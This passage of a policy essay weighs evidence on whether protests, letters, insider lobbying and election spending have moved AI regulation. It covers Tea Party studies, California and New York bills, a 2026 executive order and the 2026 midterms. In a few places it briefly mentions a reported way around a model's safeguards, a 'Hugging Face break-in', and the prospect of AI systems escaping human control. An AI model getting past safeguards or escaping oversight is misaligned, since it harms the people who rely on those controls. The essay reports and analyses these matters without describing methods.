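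The Republican share of the vote in the 2010 midterms was about 1.6 percentage points higher in counties that stayed dry than in similar counties that got at least a tenth of an inch of rain. Strong support for the Tea Party was about six points higher in dry districts, a large difference given an average of 12%. Democrats who represented dry districts were nine points more likely to retire.

The rallies also affected how sitting members of Congress voted. In 2010 a representative from a dry district cast about one more conservative vote out of the 24 that the American Conservative Union scored. The change was small, and Congress still passed the Affordable Care Act that March over the movement's fierce opposition. The rallies did more by changing who sat in Congress. Madestam and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the rallies won Republicans 3.2 to 5.8 million extra votes.

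Each additional protester brought in about 12 Republican votes. Madestam and colleagues think this happened because people met at the rallies and went on to form local groups. Counties where it stayed dry on the day of the rallies had about 13% more Tea Party organisers a year later, and roughly twice the attendance at the next round of rallies. The pattern would not be explained by politicians simply treating attendance as a signal of what voters believe. Attendance that is low because of rain is not evidence of voters' beliefs, and any false impression it gave should have faded as better information arrived, but the effect on representatives' votes did not fade.

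That supports PauseAI's argument for building an organisation before a crisis. But the Tea Party drew half a million people on its first day, which gave it far more potential organisers than any AI group has had.

### How reliable are the protest studies?

Rain affects many things besides protests, and Mellon (2025) argues in *Rain, Rain, Go Away* that this undermines many such studies. Drawing on 289 earlier studies, Mellon lists 194 possible ways for weather to affect an outcome other than through the cause being studied. Some of these effects could plausibly be large enough to overturn published results.

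Madestam and colleagues partly defended the Tea Party study by testing whether rain on other April days also seemed to change votes, as it should if April rain generally affected voting. None of the dates they tried from 1980 to 2008 produced a combined effect as large as 15 April 2009. Rain on that day may still have affected votes partly through the press, since newspapers covered wet rallies less. The figure of 12 votes per protester would then be unreliable, but the rallies would still have caused the change in votes.

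Other studies fail the same check. *Do Protests Work*, another EA Forum review, assesses five natural experiments on protest. Its author had donated to PauseAI's US branch and admits hoping that protests work. In a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, rain a month before the protests seemed to affect votes almost as much as rain during them, so the reviewer left that study out. In a study of the first Earth Day, in 1970, places where it rained that day had more birth defects in the 1980s, perhaps because weaker local campaigning led to weaker pollution control. This study did much better on the check, because rain on other days did not predict birth defects.

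Researchers who find that a protest achieved nothing may never publish the result. A commenter on *Protest movements*, responding to a review that had counted supportive studies, pointed out that if 1,000 studies tested a useless tactic, about 50 would find a statistically significant effect by chance. *Do Protests Work* pools the results for the Tea Party and the 2017 Women's March, then tries to allow for unpublished studies by adding an imaginary one with no effect for each real one. This reduced the average effect of 1% of the population protesting from about 12 percentage points of vote share to 6.4, which was no longer statistically significant. *Do Protests Work* still reports 90% confidence that protests work in some contexts.

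Researchers can also avoid the problem by studying every large protest instead of a famous one. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, examined 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, on issues from climate change to immigration. The protests produced a lot of online activity but had minimal effects on opinion, voting or legislation. They generally caused no backlash either, unless they became violent.

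*Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), an earlier version of the study, found that online interest returned to normal within two weeks. Even the first Women's March, with over four million participants, had no consistent effect on political attitudes. The protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020 were the exception, increasing support for the Democrats and legislative activity on racial issues.

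These findings are hard to reconcile with the Tea Party study. One explanation is that many recent protests spread through social media and left no stable organisation behind, whereas Tea Party groups kept working until the midterms. The Tea Party may also have been as unusual as the George Floyd protests, and researchers may have chosen to study it because it looked successful.

There is less evidence on legislation. Sato and Haselswerdt (2022) found that marches for gun control after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, were associated with, and may have contributed to, the progress of state gun-control measures. The marches did not seem to discourage measures that loosened gun laws. Gillion's research on civil rights protests, as summarised by Climate Advocacy Lab, found that politicians became about 1% more likely to back a bill for every ten protests they heard about in their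 district. AI campaigners would struggle to hold that many in each of the 435 House districts.

Protests can affect votes outside the United States too. In *Is Demonstrating against the Far Right Worth It*, Lagios, Méon and Tojerow (2022) used rainfall to estimate the effect of the demonstrations against Jean-Marie Le Pen during France's 2002 presidential election, and found that larger demonstrations lost him votes. But those protesters were opposing a famous politician in an election already under way, and didn't need anyone to write or pass a law.

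### Do average citizens get what they want?

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that the public had much less influence. They took 1,779 proposals from polls of Americans between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each within four years. They compared these outcomes with the wishes of middle-income people, affluent people and organised interest groups. After they allowed for what the affluent and the interest groups wanted, middle-income opinion made almost no difference. When 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

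Critics replied that the middle class and the affluent usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the data and found that majorities of both groups took the same side on about nine in ten proposals. When the groups disagreed, the affluent won 53% of the time, slightly more often than the middle class. Peter Enns argued that average citizens can therefore be well represented even if politicians listen mainly to richer ones. Gilens answered that average citizens would then be getting their way by coincidence, and could not count on it when the two groups disagreed.

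The wider literature is inconclusive. *Writing Your Representatives* cites a systematic review by Elkjær and Klitgaard (2021), in which some studies found that public opinion mattered a great deal and others found that elites or interest groups mattered far more. The findings depended on the researchers' methods.

People with high incomes put less weight on safety, so AI could be one of the subjects on which they disagree with the wider public. Gilens and Page would then expect lawmakers to discount the public's preference. But they measured support by what people told pollsters, and probably few of those people had written to a lawmaker about the proposal. Their study therefore offers little evidence about what happens when voters organise. Advocates of public campaigns can accept its bleakest finding, because they also believe that governments ignore majorities that stay silent.

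### The Big Ask and the Climate Change Act

Britain's Climate Change Act is an example of an ambitious law that passed with mass pressure behind it. In May 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth launched a campaign called the Big Ask with Thom Yorke, the singer of Radiohead. The group wanted a law that would bind British governments to cut greenhouse gas emissions, which no country then had. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined a coalition behind the demand, according to lgonza. 412 MPs, or 64% of the House of Commons, signed a motion supporting such a law. The government announced a bill about 18 months after the launch, and the Act became law in November 2008.

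The Big Ask had about 310 letter-writers for every MP and generated roughly 20 times as much constituent mail as ControlAI's emails did. The campaign also relied on lobbying, for which Friends of the Earth had several times as many people as ControlAI has.

The 412 MPs signed an early day motion, which works much like a petition for members of Parliament. Such motions hardly ever lead to a debate and commit nobody to a vote, so the signatures are less impressive than they look. The government's decision to turn the demand into a bill was more important, though the campaign may not have caused it.

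Much of the British elite was already sympathetic. Tony Blair had made climate change a priority of Britain's G8 presidency in 2005. David Cameron became Conservative leader that December, set out to make his party greener, and called for a climate bill before the government announced one. A few weeks before that announcement, the government published the Stern Review, in which the economist Nicholas Stern argued that cutting emissions would cost far less than leaving climate change unchecked. Parliament passed the Act almost unanimously.

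Supporters of insider work could argue that the letters weren't needed to produce the Act, because two parties were competing to look green and a respected economist had told them that action was affordable. Campaigners would reply that Cameron was competing for voters whom groups like Friends of the Earth had spent years persuading, and that ministers could easily have chosen another voluntary target instead of a law. The campaign probably affected the form and timing of the law. Because the government was not hostile, the campaign's success is not evidence that letters can overcome one that is.

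The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on Britain's membership of the EU, is a similar case. lgonza credits it with contributing to a constitutional change, a far bigger result than most campaigns achieve. But when the campaign began in March 2011, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum and much of the press supported one. By October, 81 Conservative MPs were willing to defy their leaders over the issue.

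AI campaigners in Washington have the public support that these two campaigns had, but they have only a few allies in Congress for ambitious measures and none in the White House.

### How far does the evidence apply to AI?

The Michigan bill had much in common with an AI safety bill. The parties had not taken clear positions on bullying, and most voters still don't strongly associate either party with AI safety. If calls moved senators as much as they moved Michigan's legislators, a bill with 50 supporters in the Senate would get about 62 votes, enough to pass. But Bergan expects a smaller effect on more prominent or partisan issues. If the effect were a quarter as large, the bill would get 53 votes and fail.

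Lawmakers in both the New Mexico and Michigan experiments also had a measure to vote on, whereas the Klobuchar bill never reached a vote. Calls from voters might persuade leaders to schedule a vote or make negotiators more willing to compromise, but neither experiment measured those effects. Polls and phone calls also don't help senators agree on whether to override state laws.

A pause on advanced AI would immediately hurt a few companies that can afford to fight it. By contrast, no industry stood to lose billions from Michigan's anti-bullying bill. The Climate Change Act did threaten rich companies, but it set long-term targets and left later governments to decide who would bear most of the cost. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics suggests that public attention matters most in cases like the AI pause, but it can't be used to estimate how much pressure would be enough.

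Tea Party supporters could also reward a political party with their votes. They wanted lower taxes and smaller government, and could expect to get some of that by voting Republican. Voters who worry about AI have no obvious party to choose. The size of protests matters too. The average county with a Tea Party rally had 815 protesters, nearly three times the turnout at PauseAI's London march.

Campaigns of this kind are slow. The Tea Party had 18 months between its rallies and the midterms, and the Big Ask needed three and a half years to get its law. If a campaign began in December 2026 and moved at the Big Ask's pace, a bill would be announced in mid-2028 and passed in mid-2030. That would be too late for anyone who expects disaster by the end of the decade. Phone calls can change votes within days, but only once there is a bill to vote on.

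## What moved AI rules forward or stopped them?

AI now has a short, mostly American political history in which to look for the effects of public pressure. None of that pressure was applied at random, and the outcome of every fight had several plausible causes. The most useful evidence is usually who changed position and what had happened just before.

### California's two bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, such as mass deaths from a weapon the model had helped to build. That ban makes the bill an ambitious measure, even though no company would have needed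 a permit.

The political arm of the Center for AI Safety helped sponsor SB 1047, which became one of the best-known state bills in the country. Its supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union and more than 100 Hollywood figures. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democratic members of Congress from California. In August Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

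Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, which might give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored how risky each use was. He had also said publicly that he worried it might discourage developers.

AIPI's polls that summer found that most Californian voters supported the bill, but Newsom had little reason to think many of them would hold a veto against him. Large employers and senior figures in his own party opposed the bill. Letters from actors made it famous, but it didn't become an issue that people voted on. Industry lobbying of Newsom, who could stop the bill alone, best explains the veto. No one knows whether a much larger campaign would have changed his mind.

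Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose something better. The group published a draft report in March 2025, and specialists sent comments. Weil and Arnold (2025), for example, argued in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that insurance could complement clear legal liability for AI companies but not replace it. Few voters probably followed this exchange. Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

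SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, makes the largest developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not forbid the release of dangerous models or create the kind of liability that Weil and Arnold discussed.

Insider work best explains what SB 53 contains, but it doesn't explain as well why the law exists. Newsom created the expert group when he vetoed SB 1047, and he might never have done so without a famous bill to replace. An advocate of quiet methods could answer that Wiener would have got the same transparency law a year earlier by asking for it first, and the facts fit both accounts.

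### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025, with only one senator voting against it. Like California's SB 1047, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It would also have allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. The bill drew far less national attention than SB 1047.

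Technology companies spent the next six months lobbying Governor Kathy Hochul. She signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended version follows SB 53 closely. It has no ban on release, and it caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept some rules stricter than California's. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them from January 2027.

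The strongest clause in both California's famous bill and New York's obscure one was a ban on releasing dangerous models. Neither governor accepted it, so neither publicity nor obscurity was enough to save it. In both states most legislators were willing to vote for an ambitious measure, perhaps partly because they expected the governor to soften it.

Charbel-Raphael's claim that a few officials matter more than a parliament holds up well in California and New York. But this concentration of power helped the companies. A governor answers for the whole state's jobs and tax revenue, and a company that threatens to invest elsewhere only has to make one person worry.

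### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's main budget bill, which passed the House by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards she hadn't known the clause was there and would have voted no if she had.

Opposition grew quickly once people found out about the ban. Forty state attorneys general objected, and 17 Republican governors later did too. Child-safety groups and unions also objected, as did musicians who wanted to keep state laws against AI imitations of their voices. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort to save the ban, agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on children and musicians. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later, after critics of the ban told her the exemptions were too weak.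 On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Fewer senators opposed the ban than voted to remove it. Cruz himself voted for removal because, once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, voting against it would only have meant losing in public. If she had kept supporting the ban, the vote would probably have been close.

Public attention mattered here in the way Culpepper's theory predicts. The clause did well while it got little attention and collapsed within six weeks of becoming known. But governors and attorneys general, rather than ordinary voters, organised most of the resistance, and they were defending their own powers as well as their constituents. They could reach senators privately and also embarrass them in the press, so the episode doesn't clearly show how much insider work and public pressure each contributed.

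It was also a defensive victory. Opponents of the ban had to remove one clause from a bill to keep the law as it was. A coalition that can do that may still be much too weak to create a licensing system, because supporters would have to write a bill, get it through committee, find 60 votes in the Senate and avoid a veto.

Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed. Trump then ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, the Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to list "onerous" state laws, and Colorado and California were likely to be the main targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the industry got much less from Trump than it had sought from Congress, though it did not have to win a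 vote.

### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had made a breakthrough in hacking ability. The White House had opposed AI regulation for more than a year, but on 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. Developers can submit a model up to 30 days before release, according to an Axios report quoted by Techdirt. The government then runs classified tests of the model's hacking ability and shares the model with federal agencies and selected companies.

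The order expressly did not authorize compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so complying meant shutting the models down worldwide. Violating export controls carries criminal penalties, so the company had little choice but to comply. It restored the models on 1 July.

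Officials had read about a way around Fable's safeguards in a report by Amazon, which runs Anthropic's models for its own customers. In Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, Stamos, a security expert, said he thought the officials had overreacted, since many publicly available models could do the same things. His interviewer noted that independent researchers who studied Amazon's findings had not found that the method produced working attack code.

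Next, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, treats these decisions as licensing in practice. He had already made that case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, so the two analyses represent one person's opinion. But people with different politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, described the system as involuntary approval in June, and so did the journalist Timothy Lee in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026).

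The government can now hold back a model, the power that makes licensing an ambitious measure. But the current system has no published standards, no application procedure and no court where a company can appeal, all of which a normal licensing system has.

### Strong action without a mass campaign

No protest movement demanded the June order or the shutdown. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, in the magazine Just Security, reports that commentators thought the order resulted from months of debate inside the administration. The industry had relied heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and had not expected the order, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). An alarming model and a few officials with existing legal powers best explain what happened. So advocates of insider work are right that strong action can come without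 a mass campaign, even from a government hostile to regulation.

It is less clear that the advocates' own methods deserve credit. Few advocates had access to the Trump administration, and security officials and the AI companies themselves seem to have persuaded it. Anthropic gave the first warning about Mythos, and Amazon gave the one about Fable. It is hard for a government to dismiss a company's account of its own product as science fiction, and safety groups can't provide that kind of account.

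Hostility to Anthropic may have helped as well. The Defense Department had been fighting the company since February and trying to label it a "supply chain risk". Lee thought the restrictions on GPT-5.6 showed that the government was not singling Anthropic out, since OpenAI had no such feud. But Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request.

The delays were also short. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI's broad launch came 12 days after its limited one. The 2023 open letter had asked for a six-month pause. The order did not stop either company from training its next model in the meantime.

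### How long will it last?

Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the current approach as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. Companies can't plan for rules they haven't seen, and Trump can end the system as easily as he began it. A statute would be much harder to remove than an executive order like President Biden's on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it in October 2023.

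Hardly anyone outside the government and the companies has seen them. The order's deadline for the classified testing process passed on 1 August without a public framework, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. Two days later, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration asking for answers. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, but in October Conner still could not find out which models it covered.

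Secrecy makes the system easier to abuse. The Center for American Progress suggests that a president could approve one company's model while holding back a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. Outsiders might never know. An AI company on good terms with the White House could also get tests relaxed without any public announcement, so voters wouldn't know to object.

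The June actions are an extreme case of the weakness critics see in insider work generally. A few officials could act fast because they needed nobody's agreement, and for the same reason nobody else can hold them to their decisions. The actions might still lead to something more lasting. The think tank wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with published reasons and a right to go to court. Republicans will also find it harder to call such a power unthinkable now that a Republican president has used it. A movement could help more with a statute than it did in June, because Congress has to vote on it and the companies will know what to lobby against.

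### What a warning shot changes

Mythos was a warning shot, an alarming but limited event that could persuade people AI is dangerous. Some advocates expect such an event to create the political will that arguments have not. Others, including PauseAI, think such an event will achieve little unless people are organised and ready to use it.

Mythos prompted officials to act, but only on hacking, the danger it illustrated. The framework that followed tests for hacking ability, and the published descriptions don't mention a test of whether a model would escape human control. The French officials whom Charbel-Raphael met reacted in the same way. A model that can hack fits the existing work of security agencies, which have budgets, staff and legal powers for foreign cyberattacks but none for an AI system pursuing its own goals.

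Other incidents suggest the same rule. In October 2025, seven weeks after newspapers reported Adam Raine's suicide, Newsom signed a law that requires companion chatbots to respond properly to users who mention killing themselves. The law doesn't address extinction. But the Hugging Face break-in quickly led to a bill about loss of control, so politicians can respond to that danger too when an event demonstrates it.

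Governments seem to have responded faster when they already had a bill or controls to use. California legislators had introduced the chatbot bill months before Raine's death became news, so they only had to finish it. The Commerce Department already had export controls. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, however, had to write a new law and persuade Congress to pass it, and more than four months later the bill was still in committee.

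This gives campaigners a reason to draft legislation and explain the danger before an incident makes people curious about it. An official who has never heard of loss of control will probably treat the next incident as hacking. But campaigners can't control when a warning incident happens, and their preparation may be wasted. The preparation also doesn't have to involve a mass movement. A well-briefed official and a large mailing list would both help to steer the reaction, and it isn't clear from AI incidents so far which helps more.

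### Who paid for the midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first general election in which rival AI groups spent heavily on congressional candidates. Most of the money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with a candidate. The largest network on the industry's side, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife also made large donations. Public First wants binding safety rules and has large donors at Anthropic. Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attack candidates they consider too close to the industry.

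Press reports often combine AI money with money from cryptocurrency companies, which is misleading. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries spent $250 million, of which $170 million came from crypto, leaving about $80 million for AI. White's spending tracker also gives the figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

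*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a different tracker and reports a slightly lower total of $72.3 million in official filings up to 6 November. The $7 million gap probably comes from which groups each tracker counts and when it stopped counting, since final filings were not due until 3 December. Estimates for single races also differ. In South Carolina's Senate race, the estimates of AI money behind the Republican Darline Graham are $3.2 million, $4.1 million and $4.8 million.

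All the trackers show substantial spending by groups that favour stronger AI regulation, so the usual picture of industry money against penniless campaigners looks out of date. In Gage's count, these groups spent $44.4 million and the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Much of the larger sum came from people who build AI. Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit linked to Public First, though *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company barred its donations from being spent on elections. Advertising to the public does not make these groups a mass movement, and they might lose much of their funding if a few donors changed their minds.

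The two main networks spent most heavily on a June primary in New York, where Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future, the industry's network, spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts their combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another supporter of regulation who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores believes the spending helped raise AI's profile, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

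After that, Leading the Future became cautious. In late October Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told him the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI. By then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

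### What the money bought

Crypto groups supplied most of the money behind what looked on election night like a joint disaster for the AI and crypto industries. The next morning, White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by AI and crypto groups had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races with a result. About $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on those losses was crypto money in a single race, for the Senate seat in Ohio. AI groups opposed to regulation spent little in competitive races, and lost nearly all of the ones they spent in.

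| Group | Aim | Results in the races that Gage and White name |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | light national rules | all 3 candidates in competitive races lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future | electing Republicans who favour AI | all 4 Senate candidates lost |
| Public First, Democratic arm | binding safety rules | all 4 candidates won |
| Public First, Republican arm | binding safety rules | 1 of 5 candidates won |
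| Tomorrow Together | defeating the industry's allies | all 6 targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | defeating the industry's allies | all 5 targets lost |

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only one competitive race for Leading the Future, in South Carolina, where Gage counts three. The other two were House races in Montana and North Carolina in which the network had spent between $500,000 and $600,000, in North Carolina only on the primary. Either way it won none. (It did back Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat who won in Florida against a Republican supported by Public First. Gage lists that victory separately from the safe seats but doesn't count it as a competitive race.)

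Public First's record is a reason not to credit these results to AI policy. The Democrats and Republicans it supported had the same donors and the same cause, but nearly all of the Republicans lost. The candidates in the first four rows of the table, plus Moskowitz, make 17 people across both sides of the AI debate. All five Democrats won, and 11 of the 12 Republicans lost. Someone who knew only each candidate's party could have predicted every result except Pete Ricketts's victory in Nebraska.

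Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so the 11 defeats claimed by the two attack groups are weak evidence that their attacks worked. Both groups list Jon Husted, the Republican who lost in Ohio, so there were really ten targets, nine of them Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, was a Democrat. His is the only defeat that the national swing clearly can't explain, and a single House race is a small sample.

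In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also find it unclear how much AI affected the congressional elections, even though they work for an organisation that wants more regulation and describe the results as a success for its cause.

The money may matter more for its effect on what lawmakers now fear. If politicians believe that opposing a super PAC will end their careers, it can get its way in many races without spending anything. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the AI industry after its losses, even if those losses had other causes. He thinks a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models will probably pass in early 2027, since Democrats could need votes from as few as four Republican senators. He made this forecast the morning after an election, and the law would also need Trump's signature. Leading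 the Future still has more than $20 million and says it will be back in 2028.

If Hashim is right, an election that was mostly about other issues did more than anything else to improve the chances of ambitious measures. Neither side in the dispute over advocacy planned this, and both will have to show that they made good use of the opportunity.

### The votes on data centres

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Some Ohio towns banned data centres outright and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. A few measures elsewhere were only advisory.

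Public pressure changed policy in these places because the voters made the policy themselves. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that residents of Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, also removed the mayor and two commissioners who had supported the project. Nothing comparable has happened to a politician over AI safety. Officials elsewhere had started to respond before the election. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, halted permits for data centres in September, and lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium.

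These votes were about data centers, not about whether AI might escape human control. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land and noise among voters' worries. Betz (2026) stresses electricity costs and local control in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. Mahoney (2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years, in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. AI safety campaigners could copy that long preparation, but they would find it harder to campaign on the same subject, because a town can refuse a building but has no vote on how a company tests its models.

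The local votes could still slow advanced AI more than any safety law passed so far. Training and running large models takes enormous computing power. The investment bank Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States. One of the Texas sites under construction, planned at 6,400 megawatts, would mainly serve Anthropic.

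A delay of that kind would apply regardless of how dangerous a model was, so it would affect careful developers, reckless ones and hospitals' computing alike. Hinojosa's proposed moratorium would last until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, so a company could meet all its conditions without making its models safer. Developers can also build in other states or abroad. The campaigners in Ohio and Texas asked for cheaper power and quieter towns, and they got them or may soon.

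## How could public advocacy backfire?

Advocacy backfires when it leaves AI harder to regulate than if nobody had campaigned. In the EA Forum's 2023 debate, an anonymous researcher at a major AI company granted that public pressure would get more done in governments and companies, and called this a huge advantage. But the researcher also gave five reasons to expect campaigns to backfire: the public would demand something crude, companies would put their effort into looking safe, governments would pass rules that merely looked good, AI risk would become controversial, and the controversy could leave governments unable to act.

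The researcher wanted a conditional pause and supported lobbying officials for one, but objected to rousing the public. The researcher worked in the industry that campaigners were attacking, and wrote when hardly anyone had campaigned. The objection can now be partly checked against later events.

### Crude demands

Public demand for an unconditional pause could crowd out a conditional one. The researcher guessed that a public campaign gets about five words to make its request, too few to describe a conditional pause. The researcher thought a conditional pause would be much better, partly because it would begin later, when scientists had more powerful models to study. It should also win wider support, since most people agree that nobody should build a system that looks very dangerous.

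Elmore answered that protesters can make the blunt demand while negotiators turn the pressure into more careful policy. The researcher accepted that this had worked for other causes, but only where the right policy was fairly obvious, which it isn't for AI.

Some protesters have been more careful than the researcher feared. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people demonstrated outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. At protests of this kind, protesters ask company heads to commit to a pause if everyone else does too, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Transformer thinks such hedged demands can rally only so many people, so a campaign that keeps its nuance may have to stay small.

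Legislators don't simply turn protesters' slogans into bills. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have banned releasing a model only if it posed an unreasonable risk. The Sanders bill goes further and would halt advanced AI development before the rules were written.

### Looking safe

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target. A school that the government ranks by exam results may teach its pupils to pass exams and little else. The researcher expected that if AI companies made public approval their target, they would fund whatever safety work sounded good. The most useful work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is technical and hard to explain, so it would get less funding. In the worst case, companies would replace their safety researchers with compliance and publicity staff. The researcher believed that the best alignment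 work happened inside the companies, and considered this harm enough by itself to oppose public campaigns.

The researcher had cited OpenAI's new Superalignment team as a sign that the company cared about safety. OpenAI dissolved the team eight months later, in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said as he left that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Few people were campaigning about the risk of extinction from AI at the time, so competition for customers explains the decision better than public pressure.

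Companies have faced much more pressure over chatbots and children. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued it. The controls may well help families, but they don't address the risk that a model could escape human control. This fits the prediction that companies fix what the public can see. It would be harmful only if OpenAI had diverted staff or money from alignment to build the controls, and nobody has shown that it did.

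Ortutay and Sanders reported that by the autumn of 2026, leaders of the top AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. These leaders may be sincere, but calling for a slowdown is also an easy way to look responsible, because their companies don't have to slow down until a government requires it.

Governments, too, can choose measures for how they look. The researcher cited environmental campaigners, who have won bans on plastic straws and opposed nuclear power, but admitted to not having checked these examples. The researcher also gave a hypothetical example involving a common training method in which people rate a model's answers. If the public turned against this method, politicians might regulate it heavily, and companies might switch to letting AI systems improve themselves, which the researcher thought would be much worse for safety.

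The AI Kill Switch Act comes close to this pattern, since it probably would not have covered the break-in that prompted it. But its sponsors introduced it two days after the news, too soon for anyone to organise a campaign, so politicians can evidently produce such a bill without a campaign behind it.

### Secret Congress

The researcher's fear of deadlock drew on "Secret Congress", a theory about how the US Congress works that Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias set out in the newsletter Slow Boring in 2021. They noticed that gun control, the minimum wage and election reform had stalled amid heavy press coverage. Meanwhile, with little public attention, large majorities from both parties had rewritten federal school policy, banned plastic microbeads from cosmetics, tightened the rules on shell companies and put $35 billion into clean energy research.

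Bazelon and Yglesias argue that the lack of attention helped these bills pass. Voters give the president credit for a popular, well-known law, so members of the other party hurt themselves by voting for it and may face a challenger in their next primary. Nobody counts an obscure bill as a win for the president. Bazelon and Yglesias cite the political scientist Frances Lee, who found that Congress divides more sharply along party lines on an issue once a president champions it. They advise advocates to educate staffers and help interested members draft bills. They make an exception for campaigns that lead to landslide election victories.

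The theory may have cause and effect backwards, because reporters write about conflict and a bill may be famous because the parties disagree about it. Congress has also passed famous bills with votes from both parties, including the $2.2 trillion pandemic relief package of March 2020, the infrastructure law of 2021 and the 2024 law forcing a sale of TikTok. And most of the quiet successes on the list either spent public money or required little of any industry. Culpepper's work on takeovers suggests that this is because low attention makes it easier to pass laws that business finds acceptable but harder to pass laws that it doesn't.

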